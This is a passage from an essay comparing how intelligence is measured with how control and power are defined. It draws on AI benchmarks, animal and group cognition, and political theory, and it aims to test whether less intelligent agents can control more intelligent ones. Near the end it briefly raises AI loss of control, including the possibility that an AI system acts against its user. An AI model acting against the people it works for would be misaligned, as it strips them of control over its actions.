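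Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings of agents can change with the choice of reference machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that if the machine doesn't have to be simple, the choice of machine can move an agent's score across almost the whole scale.

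Leike and Hutter's most striking example is AIXI, an imaginary agent with unlimited computing power that gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine. They describe an environment where AIXI's first move leads to zero reward forever and any other first move leads to full reward forever. They then choose weights that give this environment, say, 99.9% of the total. AIXI now scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. They also show that for every computable way of behaving, including doing nothing, some choice of weights brings its score as close to the maximum as one likes.

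The same construction works for any two agents, A and B, that would respond differently to the same situation. If nearly all the weight is on an environment that leads both agents into that situation and then rewards only one agent's response, that agent ranks higher, whether it is A or B. Someone who picks the weights after seeing who is in control can therefore make almost any pair fit the control claim or contradict it.

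The machines in these proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. But nobody has worked out what makes a machine natural. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to find out by looking at how easily machines simulate one another, but the calculation he needed had no solution. Another idea is to allow only machines with a short translator to and from some standard machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that someone then has to choose the standard machine.

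A more modest use of the formula would be to score agents on several ordinary machines and accept only the rankings that hold on all of them. The scores would still be approximate, because no program can calculate *K* for every environment.

### Counting every task equally

If all possible problems are instead given equal weight, every search method does equally well on average. David Wolpert and William Macready proved this in their no-free-lunch theorems, published in 1997.

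For example, suppose there are three closed boxes, each of which either holds a coin or is empty, and a searcher may open two. There are eight ways to fill the boxes. A searcher who opens the two on the left finds at least one coin in six of the eight cases. So does a searcher who opens the two on the right, and so does one who starts in the middle and uses the result to choose the next box. Cleverness doesn't help, because looking in one box gives the searcher no information about the others.

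Which boxes a searcher opens does matter if the coins follow a pattern. Suppose someone always fills the three boxes from the right, so there are only four possible cases: no coins, one on the right, two on the right, or three. A searcher who opens the two boxes on the right succeeds in three of the four cases, while one who opens the two on the left succeeds in two.

Igel and Toussaint give the exact condition in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. Every problem in the set must be equally likely, and the set must contain every rearrangement of each problem. The eight ways of filling the boxes meet this condition. The four that follow the pattern don't, because they include the arrangement with a single coin on the right but not the one with a single coin on the left. Igel and Toussaint add that very few sets of problems meet the condition, and that the problems people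 face in practice are unlikely to.

*Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) gives a reason to distrust equal weights. Most possible problems have almost no structure, so equal weights go mainly to problems that are close to random noise. No agent can learn anything useful from these, so a person does no better than a snail. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure because they don't weight environments equally. They are right, but any differences they find between agents then depend on the unequal weights.

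Wolpert thinks people who reject equal weights should justify the weights they prefer. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) suggests a more basic question in reply, which is why anyone should accept any particular weights, including equal ones. Choosing unequal weights doesn't by itself remove the problem. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) describes a version of the theorems that compares search methods across all possible weightings. In that version, a method that does better than another on some weightings does correspondingly worse on the rest.

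A choice of tasks is much easier to justify when two agents share a world. A researcher comparing managers with their assistants can record which problems come up in offices and how often. Those frequencies would not suit a comparison of crows, and they don't establish who is more intelligent in an absolute sense. But the researcher can collect them without knowing who is in charge, and they give no weight to random noise.

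### Environments as voters

Adding up rewards is also a problem because rewards from different tasks have no common unit. It isn't clear how many points in chess are worth as much as one correct diagnosis. Alexander avoids the question by treating environments as voters in an election. Each environment votes for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it, or for a tie if they earn the same. A lead of 10,000 points counts no more than a lead of 0.00001. Alexander defends this by noting that one can multiply all the rewards in an environment by 10,000 without changing anything else about it.

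Deciding the election by simple majority can produce circular rankings. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with finitely many voters and at least three candidates, only a dictatorship meets two modest conditions: a candidate whom everyone prefers to another must rank higher, and the ranking of two candidates must depend only on how voters rank those two. In Alexander's election, the three candidates are "A is more intelligent", "B is more intelligent" and "they are equally intelligent", so a dictatorship means that a single environment settles every comparison.

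A single environment can't measure intelligence. For any agent in a given environment, Alexander describes a second agent that repeats the first agent's moves from memory and ignores everything that happens. Both agents earn exactly the same reward in that environment.

Arrow's result doesn't hold for infinitely many voters, and here the voters are environments, of which there are infinitely many. Alexander uses an ultrafilter, which is in effect a list of winning coalitions. Each coalition is a set of environments that can decide the election by voting the same way. If you divide the environments into two groups, exactly one is on the list. If two sets are on the list, so is their overlap. Alexander proves that these rules always produce a verdict and that the ranking is transitive, so if A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C.

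However, someone still has to choose the winning coalitions, and this choice matters as much as the choice of weights did. If the environments are divided into those that first show the agent an even number and those that first show it an odd one, one group wins and results in the other don't affect the ranking. Suppose A does better in all the even environments and B in all the odd ones. Alexander proves that an agent that acts like A in the even environments and like B in the odd ones always ranks level with A or with B, even though it would seem more intelligent than either.

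Alexander acknowledges that nobody can use his method to rank two actual agents, because it requires a non-dictatorial ultrafilter. Mathematicians can prove that these exist, but it is impossible to give an example of one. He also notes that agent A may rank above agent B in one such election and below B in another. Other voting rules might be possible, he adds, because Arrow's theorem assumes more freedom in how voters vote than environments have.

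### Ranking only the clear cases

Ranking by dominance requires neither weights nor elections. Under this rule, one agent is more intelligent than another only if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. Agent A in the table above doesn't dominate agent B, because B does better in the second environment, so the rule leaves them unranked.

If the tasks include all computable environments, the rule ranks no agent above another. Leike and Hutter prove this by showing that, for any agent and any rival that seems to dominate it, they can construct an environment where the agent does better. The environment leads both to a point where they act differently, then gives the agent full reward forever and the rival nothing.

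With a finite list of tasks, dominance ranks some pairs of agents. An adult probably dominates a newborn on any list that measures what agents can already do, so the rule can rank the mother above her baby in Hinton's example. But it can't rank a shepherd above his dog if the list includes following a scent.

A long list of tasks makes dominance rare. Suppose that success on each of ten tasks were unrelated to success on the others, and that two agents were equally likely to come out ahead on each task. The chance that one of them would come out ahead on all ten is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 1 in 500.

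### When success on one task goes with success on others

People's mental abilities are correlated, which is the basis for the general factor *g*. Two tests typically correlate at about 0.5. At that correlation, if scores follow a bell curve, someone who beats another person on one test has a two-in-three chance of beating them on the other. With ten such tests, the chance that one of two randomly chosen people beats the other on all ten is 2/11, or about 18%, compared with about 1 in 500 if the tests were independent. Most pairs therefore still can't be ranked by dominance.

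Total scores are much more useful. If two batteries of ten tests each had no test in common and every correlation between tests were still 0.5, their totals would correlate at 0.91 and put about 86% of randomly chosen pairs of people in the same order. Most of the other pairs would be people with similar scores. The evidence from real tests is at least as encouraging. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that batteries that different researchers built independently have yielded general factors that correlate above 0.95.

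When comparing people, using a broad battery of tasks is a good answer to the worry that rankings depend on which tasks are chosen. Leike and Hutter reversed rankings by putting nearly all the weight on a single environment, which a broad battery doesn't do. If a manager scores well below her assistant on one broad battery, she will very probably score below him on another.

Scores on AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, also tend to rise and fall together. Krakauer collected results for 39 language models released between 2019 and 2025. The correlations between eight of the benchmarks were all positive and averaged 0.82. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, a 2026 paper, found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks, a larger share than in people. *Quantifying construct validity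 in large language model evaluations*, another 2026 paper, reviews two earlier studies that found average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73.

These numbers probably overstate how well one ability predicts another. Early models were bad at everything and later ones are good at most things, so a comparison across several years produces high correlations even if models from the same year have quite different strengths. Similarly, height and spelling ability would correlate strongly among schoolchildren of all ages, because older children are taller and spell better.

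Krakauer therefore looked at separate periods. On four benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 on, when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering. The first group had only eight models and the second only four, so he treats the decline as provisional. Even in the data for all years, scores on a test of writing code and a test of difficult general knowledge were nearly unrelated, with a correlation of 0.04.

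*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used far more data, from over 4,000 language models on a public leaderboard. It compared six statistical models of how abilities might be related. One of the best at predicting answers not used to fit it combined a general factor with a separate factor for each of the six benchmarks. The paper also found that larger language models are better overall, but that progress on one benchmark can go with worse performance on another. Many of the 4,000 language models are modified copies of a few originals, so they provide less evidence than 4,000 independent models would.

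So broad tests can often rank two language models, especially if one is much newer, but the ranking is less reliable when the models are about equally good and have different strengths. As with *g*, the correlations also hold only within one kind of agent. Deep Blue, for example, was skilled at chess but had no vocabulary.

### Agents with different senses and motives

Comparisons between species raise another problem, since an animal can fail a test for reasons other than a lack of intelligence. In the 1980s, the psychologist Euan Macphail proposed that vertebrates other than humans do not differ in intelligence, either in kind or in amount. *Arthropod Intelligence?* explains that he attributed species differences in test results to what he called contextual variables, such as motivation and perception. For example, a fish might do worse than a rat because it is less interested in the food.

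Macphail was right that such differences can mislead. Legg and Hutter mention that rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through their other senses. A researcher who tested rats only with pictures would underestimate them, and might not notice, because people rely heavily on sight.

Most of Macphail's colleagues were unconvinced. Colombo, Scarf and Zentall (2021), in *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*, recall that two critics called his hypothesis "the epitaph on the head stone of comparative cognition". Later evidence also counts against it. Monkeys and apes learn to sort pictures faster when a single feature determines the correct answer, but pigeons do not. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail’s Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, conclude from research on birds that intelligence does vary between species.

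A defender of Macphail can always answer that the pigeons faced the wrong kind of test. *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, which is fairly sympathetic to him, admits that it may be impossible to prove him wrong, because researchers may never be sure that they have made the conditions suitable for every species. Someone could protect the control claim from counterexamples in the same way, by saying that the tests underrated the agent in control every time a less intelligent agent seems to control a more intelligent one.

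Researchers can reasonably blame an animal's failure on the test conditions, rather than a lack of ability, only if they can check that explanation. If pigeons fail because they aren't hungry enough, hungrier pigeons should do better. If they fail because the pictures are hard to see, larger pictures should help. When a species keeps failing after researchers have varied the food, the senses the task relies on and the movements it requires, a lack of ability becomes the more likely explanation.

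The psychologist Chaz Firestone applies a distinction from linguistics to comparisons between people and machines. Competence is what an agent has the knowledge or capacity to do, and performance is what it actually does in a given situation. A horse might understand that a latch keeps the gate shut but be unable to lift the latch with its hooves. Similarly, a program may fail a test because it can't read the format of the questions, and a person may fail because the questions flash past too quickly.

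Intelligence is closer to competence than to performance, so a fair comparison should give each agent a suitable way to show what it can do. A fixed test is therefore less useful, but adapting the test to suit one agent may make it easier as well as fairer. For example, replacing a latch with a lever that a horse can push may also remove the part of the problem that required thought.

*Efficient Test of General Intelligence Requires Cognitive Proximity of Agents*, a 2025 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, argues that nobody can rank the intelligence of very different agents both accurately and efficiently. This is plausible, because a short test is informative about a person when researchers already know from many other people which abilities tend to go together. Nobody knows this about a group that includes crows, companies and programs, so a researcher comparing them has to test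 each ability that matters, in conditions that suit each agent.

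## How the agent's boundary, time and resources change who counts as more intelligent

Two researchers who agree on the tasks can still disagree about which agent is more intelligent. When testing a manager, for example, they might differ on whether she can consult her department, whether she has an hour or a week, and whether she can use a computer or only a pencil. Scale-dependence means that a ranking can change with such choices about an agent's boundary, time and resources.

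### Ants and people with the same puzzle

Comparing a group with one of its members is usually hard because the two face different problems. Nobody can give a brain and a single neuron the same test. *The 2025 motile active matter roadmap*, a survey of research on things that move themselves, suggests using puzzles that animals meet both alone and in groups. Ants, for example, carry small pieces of food home alone and large ones together, and may have to get through narrow gaps either way.

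In *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans* (2025), Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues gave ants and people a puzzle of this kind, in which they had to move a T-shaped load through three chambers connected by two narrow slits. The most obvious first move, pushing the long end of the T into the first slit, is a mistake. The researchers built the maze in several sizes with the same proportions. According to the Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024), the ants, about 3 mm long, worked alone, in groups of about seven or in groups of about 80. People worked alone, in groups of six to nine or in groups of 26.

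The ants mistook the load for food and tried to take it to their nest. The people pulled on handles that measured force. Some human groups could talk freely. In others, the researchers banned speech and gestures, and some people wore surgical masks and sunglasses, so that they could communicate only by pulling, much as the ants do.

Giancotti's *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People* gives approximate success rates from the study. Very few single ants ever solved the puzzle. Small groups eventually solved it about half the time, and large groups always did if they had enough tries. People solved it in fewer than 13 attempts about 60% of the time when working alone, about 75% in groups that could talk, and about 17% in silent groups.

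To find out how the ants did it, Dreyer and colleagues simulated them with simple rules. An ant that has just grabbed the load pulls it towards the nest for about ten seconds. After that, she mostly pulls in the direction the load is already moving. In a large group, one newcomer has little effect, so the load keeps going and slides along a wall until it reaches an opening. Its steady movement works as a short-term memory that no single ant has. Small groups move the load more erratically and get stuck in dead ends. The simulated ants performed much like the real ones.

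Silent groups of people also tended to follow whoever pulled first, but this made them worse than individuals. They often tried the most obvious move, which was usually wrong. One possible reason is that people supported the move they expected others to choose instead of the one they thought best.

People did better than ants on average in the experiment, although the best ant groups beat the worst human groups. Ofer Feinerman, whose laboratory ran the study, told Nautilus that one person solves the puzzle more easily than a large group of ants. The clearest differences were within each species. A group of 80 ants did better than one ant, while a silent group of people did worse than one person. A group is therefore not always more intelligent than its members, even on a single task.

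Whether the ants' success counts as intelligence depends on the definition. If intelligence means achieving goals, 80 ants are more intelligent than one, at least at moving loads. If it means finding another way when the usual one fails, the answer is less clear. Dreyer and colleagues assume that the ants follow the same rules whatever the shape of the maze, and a single puzzle can't settle the question.

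Whenever one side is a group, the control claim depends on where we draw the agent's boundary. Suppose a founder who can't design a suspension bridge runs a company of 500 engineers that can. If we treat her as separate from the company, a less intelligent agent seems to control a more intelligent one, which would be a counterexample to the claim. If we count her as part of the company, there is only one agent and no counterexample. A researcher could also compare her with each engineer separately, and might get a different answer for each pair.

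### Whether groups have a general ability

The bridge is only one task. Before calling the company more intelligent than another, we would want to know whether groups that do well on one task also do well on others. In 2010, the psychologist Anita Woolley and her colleagues looked for a general factor in groups, like *g* in individuals. They gave 192 small groups tasks such as solving visual puzzles, thinking of uses for a brick and planning a shopping trip, according to *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025).

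Woolley's team found a single factor, *c*, that accounted for 43 to 44% of the variation in scores. It correlated at 0.52 with how well groups played checkers against a computer and at 0.28 with how well they did on an architectural design task. Its correlation with the average intelligence of a group's members was only 0.15. Groups tended to have a higher *c* when their members shared the talking more equally and were better at reading emotions.

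The figure of 43% should be compared with a baseline of 20% rather than zero, because the first of Woolley's two studies used five tasks. Even if five tasks are completely unrelated, a standard analysis still produces a first component that accounts for one fifth of the variation.

*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 studies covering 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor. How well a group worked together predicted its score on this factor better than its members' individual skill did. But the average correlation between group tasks was only 0.27, compared with about 0.5 between mental tests taken by individuals. If scores follow a bell curve, a group that beats another on one task has about a 59% chance of beating it on a second, compared with about 67% for individuals. Broad tests could still rank groups,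 but less reliably than individuals. Two separate batteries of ten tasks would put about 79% of pairs of groups in the same order, compared with 86% of pairs of individuals.

These calculations depend on results that other researchers have had trouble reproducing. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) reviewed 19 samples, seven of them from researchers independent of Woolley and her co-authors. Every independent attempt to reproduce the factor failed at least partly, while every attempt by Woolley and her co-authors succeeded. In the paper's meta-analysis, the factor correlated at 0.26 with performance on other group tasks. The average IQ of a group's members correlated at only 0.06 with performance, but this estimate came from five samples, and the average across three earlier meta-analyses was 0.28. Most of the studies reviewed were also too small to detect such correlations reliably.

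Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, point out that the meta-analysis by Riedl and colleagues included only studies by its own authors. In their own test of 29 student groups, two factors fitted the scores better than one, but this evidence is also weak because the sample is small. They also mention research by Bates and Gupta in which members' average IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, which would mean that *c* mostly measures individual intelligence. Another review, by Graf-Drasch and colleagues, found a single factor only for tasks with clear right answers, such as logic puzzles.

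Two of the factor's defenders have since co-written a more detailed account, *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025). It reanalysed the 22 studies and found that a hierarchical model with separate factors for collective memory, attention and reasoning fitted best. Even if independent researchers confirm the model, it can't, like *g*, rank agents of different kinds, such as a company and its founder. Ranking them requires giving both the same tasks, as the ant experiment did.

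### A man and his notebook

An agent's boundary could also extend beyond people to include tools and surroundings. In *Extended Intelligence*, Barack and Jaegle (2022) define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully and argue that no agent has it alone. They adapt an example from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. A man with Alzheimer's disease uses a notebook to find his way around Manhattan. Another has no notebook but eventually reaches the museum he wants, after many wrong turns, because the streets form a regular grid. A third, who has lost his phone in the woods, has no grid to follow and wanders at random.

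Barack and Jaegle compare each man to the battery in an electric circuit. A battery, a wire and a socket can light a bulb together, but none of them can do it alone, so the ability doesn't belong to the battery. Similarly, the second man can navigate in Manhattan, but not without its streets. Barack and Jaegle conclude that the ability to navigate belongs to the man and the streets together, and in the first man's case to the man, the streets and the notebook. They call such a combination an agent-in-context.

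They address the objection that an ability can depend on something outside its owner. A plant needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen, for example, but the carbon dioxide in the air isn't part of the plant. They answer that things needed for every type of task, such as the oxygen a person breathes, don't count as part of the intelligent system, while things needed only for some tasks can count. Oddly, this rule could include a notebook that helps only with navigation but would exclude a phone that its owner needs for everything, though one would expect the phone to be the more likely part of the system.

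Barack and Jaegle also conclude that the intelligence of different agents is incommensurable, meaning that no single scale can measure all of it. They allow comparisons on a fixed set of tasks in a fixed context, so the control claim could still be tested under those conditions. For example, a researcher could give two men the same notebook and send them along the same streets. If one reaches his destination more often, the difference must come from the men, because everything else is the same.

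If the same man also does better without the notebook, and in the woods, it is reasonable to call him the better navigator without mentioning a context. Researchers have to test how often rankings hold across contexts, because they can't learn this from the comparison with a circuit.

The argument causes another problem for the control claim, because Barack and Jaegle count other agents as part of an agent's context. A manager's context then includes her brilliant assistant. If she gets credit for everything the two can do together, she will rarely rank below him, and the pair will no longer be a likely counterexample to the claim. But his context also includes her, so he could claim the same credit. To find out which of them is more intelligent, a researcher has to test each without the other's help.

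### How much time each agent gets

The man with the notebook does better than the man without it only if there is a time limit. After an hour, he has probably reached the museum and the other man hasn't, but by the end of a long day both may have arrived.

More time can also reverse a ranking. Suppose Ada solves six puzzles an hour but gets stuck after 12 puzzles, while Bo solves two an hour and never gets stuck. Ada leads six to two after one hour. They are tied after six hours, and after ten hours Bo leads 20 to 12.

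In the maze experiment, whether groups that could talk look better than individuals also depends on whether one counts the time they spent talking. These groups solved the puzzle within a given number of attempts more often than individuals did, but they talked for tens of seconds before they started moving, and Giancotti notes that they were considerably slower than all the others. The Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans* describes these groups' performance as similar to that of the average person in the group.

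In 2024 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that whether AI systems or human experts scored higher on RE-Bench, a set of seven research problems in machine learning, depended on the time limit. With a total of two hours per problem, the best AI systems scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the AI systems. These results are for 2024 systems, and newer ones may outscore people at longer time limits or at any time limit.

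METR also got the 32-hour total by adding up the time from separate attempts, and it kept the best score. Each expert attempt lasted eight hours, so the human score for 32 hours was in effect the best of four attempts, usually by different people. The comparison therefore changed the boundary of the human agent as well as the time.

To test the control claim, time limits should match the situation in which one agent might control the other. A prison guard may have a few seconds to notice that something is wrong, while a prisoner may have years to plan an escape. Testing both for an hour would reveal little about who will outwit whom. But giving each the time they would have in prison wouldn't show which is more intelligent, because the prisoner's extra time is an advantage separate from intelligence.

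### Separating intelligence from resources

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, separates an agent's intelligence from its power. He takes intelligence to be the cleverness of the agent's program, and power to be the resources the program can use, including its tools and even the computer it runs on. If two programs have the same resources, the more intelligent one achieves more, or achieves the same in less time. Two copies of one program are equally intelligent, but the copy with more resources will win.

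On this view, a very clever agent can beat a stupid one that has far more resources, but it loses if it has only human servants and the stupid one has sufficiently advanced technology. The rich employer with a brilliant, penniless assistant therefore remains a possible counterexample to the control claim. Separating intelligence from resources also suits the gap version, which holds resources fixed.

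Engineers can apply this definition to two programs by running both on the same computer. Nobody can run one person's way of thinking on another person's brain, so a researcher comparing people has to treat the brain as part of the agent and equalise only what lies outside it, such as money, tools and time to think.

Separating people's intelligence from their resources can be hard, because people develop their abilities around the resources they have. Barack and Jaegle imagine Fred, a master maker of stone axes, and George, who lives in the year 3000 and makes far better tools by pressing a few buttons. George's advantage comes from his machines, but it doesn't follow that Fred is more intelligent or would have done better than George if Fred had grown up in George's world. Fred's success depended partly on his skilled hands and his willingness to obey a master for years, which might not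 help him there.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that separating intelligence from power directs attention to the wrong property. According to Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence*, they argue that risk assessments should focus on power, not intelligence. People already owe much of what they can do to tools, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to continue this trend. They consider it misleading to compare an AI system with an unaided person, because people will have AI too. They also think many tasks involve so much unavoidable error that even a much more intelligent agent couldn't do dramatically better.

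To see how the two approaches differ, suppose Ruth takes a mathematics exam with a calculator and Sam takes it without one. Ruth is better at working out which calculation a problem needs, while Sam makes fewer mistakes in arithmetic. Their marks out of 100 would be as follows:

| | Ruth | Sam |
|---|---|---|
| Without a calculator | 60 | 80 |
| With a calculator | 95 | 85 |

Narayanan and Kapoor's approach treats Ruth and her calculator as one unit, which scores 95 to Sam's 80, so Ruth is more capable. On Yudkowsky's approach, the calculator is a resource, so the comparison is fair only if both have one or neither does. Ruth does better if both have one, and Sam does better if neither does. Requiring equal resources is therefore not enough, because someone still has to decide which resources both should have. Barack and Jaegle use the same example to argue that an exam with a calculator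 is a different task from one without, because it calls for different skills.

Ranking by dominance works the same way for resources as for tasks. A professional mathematician will beat a ten-year-old whether both have calculators or neither does, so the mathematician ranks higher, but Ruth and Sam can't be ranked by this rule.

If Ruth is also Sam's boss, the pair is a counterexample to the control claim if neither has a calculator, but not if both do or only she does. Someone who only wants to predict whether Ruth will get her way should probably follow Narayanan and Kapoor and consider everything she can use. But that approach can't show whether intelligence matters for control, because it doesn't separate the effect of her reasoning from the effect of her calculator.

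Treating a person and an AI system as one unit also makes it impossible to ask whether the person controls the system. Even Narayanan and Kapoor have to separate the two when they predict that people's work will increasingly consist of controlling AI, for instance by monitoring and auditing it. A calculator will never act against Ruth, so we lose little by counting it as part of her, but an AI system might act against its user, just as an assistant might act against his manager. A researcher who wants to know whether the user is in control therefore has to measure what the user can do without the system's help.

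## What it means for one agent to control another

Roughly, one agent controls another when the second agent's behaviour reliably follows the first agent's goals and would change if those goals changed. People who agree that an assistant is more intelligent than his manager can still disagree about whether the assistant or the manager is in control. She sets his tasks and can dismiss him, but he writes the reports she bases her decisions on. Political scientists and philosophers have defined several related ideas more carefully, and some pairs of agents count as control under one definition but not another.

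### Power as a change in probability

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. He compared two men who give orders to drivers. One stands on a street corner and commands everyone to drive on the right, which they do. The other is a policeman who orders drivers to turn at a junction where most would have gone straight, and they turn. By Dahl's definition, only the policeman has power over the drivers, because the first man's drivers would have kept to the right anyway.

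He measured the amount of power with a subtraction:

*M* = *p*₁ − *p*₂

Here *p*₁ is the probability that B does a certain thing if A acts in a certain way, and *p*₂ is the probability that B does it if A doesn't. Dahl imagines a student, Jones, who has a 1% chance of reading a particular book over the holidays. If a polite request from Dahl leaves the chance at 1%, then *M* is 0.01 − 0.01 = 0, and the request gives Dahl no power over Jones's reading. If a threat to fail Jones raises the chance to 99%, *M* is 0.98. *M* can also be negative. If a son would otherwise stay at home, but goes swimming whenever his father asks him to stay and mow the lawn, the father has a kind of negative power over him.

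Dahl thought *M* could rank two people only if they had power over comparable people in comparable matters. He could get ten students to turn up for an exam on a Friday afternoon almost without fail, while the New Haven police could keep about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying. He saw no way to decide who had more power, because the two cases differ in the number of people, the behaviour and the change in probability, and these have no common unit. Winning over 49 senators is also not the same as winning over 49 undergraduates. When the people and the behaviour are the same, however, *M* gives a transitive ranking.

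Rankings of power depend on the issue, much as rankings of intelligence depend on the tasks. Dahl and two colleagues ranked 34 American senators by their influence on Senate votes between 1946 and 1954. Six of the 12 who ranked highest on tax and economic policy were among the 12 who ranked lowest on foreign policy.

These rankings relied on how senators voted, because nobody had kept systematic records of what they did before the vote. Dahl pointed out that a senator who always guessed how the majority would vote, and voted the same way, would rank at the top despite having no influence on anyone. He called this the problem of the chameleon. An assistant who works out what his manager already wants and then recommends it would look powerful for the same reason.

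### From influence to control

Dahl used "power", "influence" and "control" interchangeably because he was looking for the basic idea behind all three. Of these, influence is closest to what *M* measures, and control requires more than that.

*M* doesn't depend on what A wants. If a dog's barking raises the chance that a neighbour closes her window from 0.1 to 0.9, the dog's *M* is 0.8, although the dog doesn't care about the window. To detect control, a researcher should compare what B does when A has one goal with what B does when A has another. Suppose an assistant finishes a report by Friday with probability 0.95 if his manager wants it by then, and with probability 0.05 if she would rather he left it until Monday. His timing depends on her goals, which it wouldn't if the probability were 0.95 in both cases.

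*M* also doesn't show whether A usually succeeds. In another of Dahl's examples, a president's televised appeal raises the chance of a Senate tax increase from 0.1 to 0.4, so *M* is 0.3. It would also be 0.3 if the appeal raised the chance from 0.7 to 1. In the first case the president has influence but still fails more often than not, so the influence is too unreliable to count as control.

Each value of *M* concerns one kind of behaviour, so a claim about control has to specify which behaviours it covers. A professor who can make Jones read a book probably can't make him sell his car. Jones may also be able to end the professor's control by dropping the course. A can still control B when B is free to leave, since an employee who could resign tomorrow may still do whatever his employer wants today. But the option to leave limits how long control lasts and how much A can demand, so a researcher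 should record what B would lose by leaving.

### Getting what one wants without causing it

The political philosopher Brian Barry separated power from luck. He defined luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and "decisiveness" as how much trying increases that probability. If the outcome in Dahl's formula is what A wants, luck is *p*₂, decisiveness is *p*₁ − *p*₂, and their sum is *p*₁, A's chance of success when A tries.

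*Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) illustrates the distinction between power and luck with Mexico and Costa Rica. If Mexico's interests are closer to those of the United States, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica, but that alone doesn't make it more powerful. Suppose Mexico gets what it wants from the United States 80% of the time without lobbying and 85% with it, while Costa Rica gets what it wants 30% of the time without lobbying and 50% with it. Mexico succeeds more often, but Costa Rica's lobbying makes four times as much difference.

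For Barry, an actor's power depends on how much opposition it can overcome, rather than on whether it is decisive. Suppose a committee of three passes a motion if at least two members vote for it. If both of Ana's colleagues favour a motion she likes, it passes whether or not she votes, so she is lucky. If one favours it, her vote decides the matter, and if neither does, she loses. Keith Dowding, who developed Barry's idea, measures power by an actor's chance of success across all the preferences that others might have. If the four combinations of her colleagues' views are equally likely, Ana gets her way in three of the four when she votes, while someone who could pass motions alone would get her way in all four. Ana's power therefore stays the same when her colleagues change their minds, even though her luck changes.

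In *Between Power and Luck*, Selck and Steunenberg (2004) applied this distinction to the European Parliament. They compared what the Parliament wanted with what it got, and asked whether its successes came from its own power or from other EU actors holding similar positions. They found evidence of both. The same question applies when a less intelligent agent seems to control a more intelligent one, because a person who always gets what he wants from a cleverer friend may just want the same things as the friend.

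Dowding also argues that some groups are systematically lucky, in that they keep getting what they want because of how society works. His main example is capitalists, who rarely have to resist socialism because politicians who want to win the next election don't try to introduce it. Lukes and Haglund object that elections depend heavily on how capitalists run their businesses, so capitalists constrain politicians without intending to. They also think that power often keeps such groups in their fortunate position.

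Agents can have power without trying to use it. An employer whose staff are afraid of her may never have to give an order. We can still distinguish her power from luck by asking what would happen if her goals changed. If her staff would then behave differently, she has some control over them. But if politicians would keep protecting private business even if its owners wanted the opposite, the owners have only been lucky.

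### Power that nobody uses

In *Domination and Subordination*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2026) says that an agent dominates a person in a choice if the agent has the power to interfere in it more or less at will, even if the agent never uses that power. Interfering means removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Suppose an employer could fire a man for his political opinions but lets him say what he likes. On Pettit's view, the employer still dominates him, because he speaks freely only with the employer's permission.

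Saying that she controls his speech would be misleading, since she has no particular goal that it follows. She could probably take control of it if she wanted to. People can also have control without domination. A manager constrained by employment law and a strong union can still decide which reports her assistant writes.

If every unused capacity counted as control, the rarity version of the control claim would be easy to refute. A lecture hall full of students could drive out a brilliant professor if they all attacked at once, and Dowding notes that at any time, some coalition of people could stop anyone else from doing what they are doing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), the usual reply is that ability includes the ability to coordinate. A group has the relevant power only if its members have already worked out how to act together or are about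 to. Students who have no reason to think that others will join in don't meet this condition.

Two agents can also dominate each other, so domination doesn't always show which of them is in charge. In an example from Andreas Schmidt, two equally good gunslingers meet where there is no law, and each has an unchecked power to kill the other. Theorists of domination also generally regard it as unjust, but a shepherd can control his dog without wronging it. We can therefore test a claim about control without making a moral judgment.

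### Control over an agent and control over outcomes

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that writers on losing control to AI seldom explain what control is. They define it as "the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, and reliably achieve those goals". The goals can't be things that are certain to happen anyway. People want the sun to rise tomorrow and it reliably does, but they don't control it. Success also can't depend on chance alone, so a lottery winner wasn't in control of winning. In Barry's terms, this definition excludes outcomes due entirely to luck.

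On this account, an agent must meet four requirements to be in control. It must be able to set goals and change them. It must also be able to repeatedly observe what is happening, decide what to do and act on the decision. It needs enough different responses to cope with whatever gets in its way, an idea from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby. Finally, the people and devices it works through must have goals that fit its own. A delivery company, for example, depends on drivers who intend to arrive on time.

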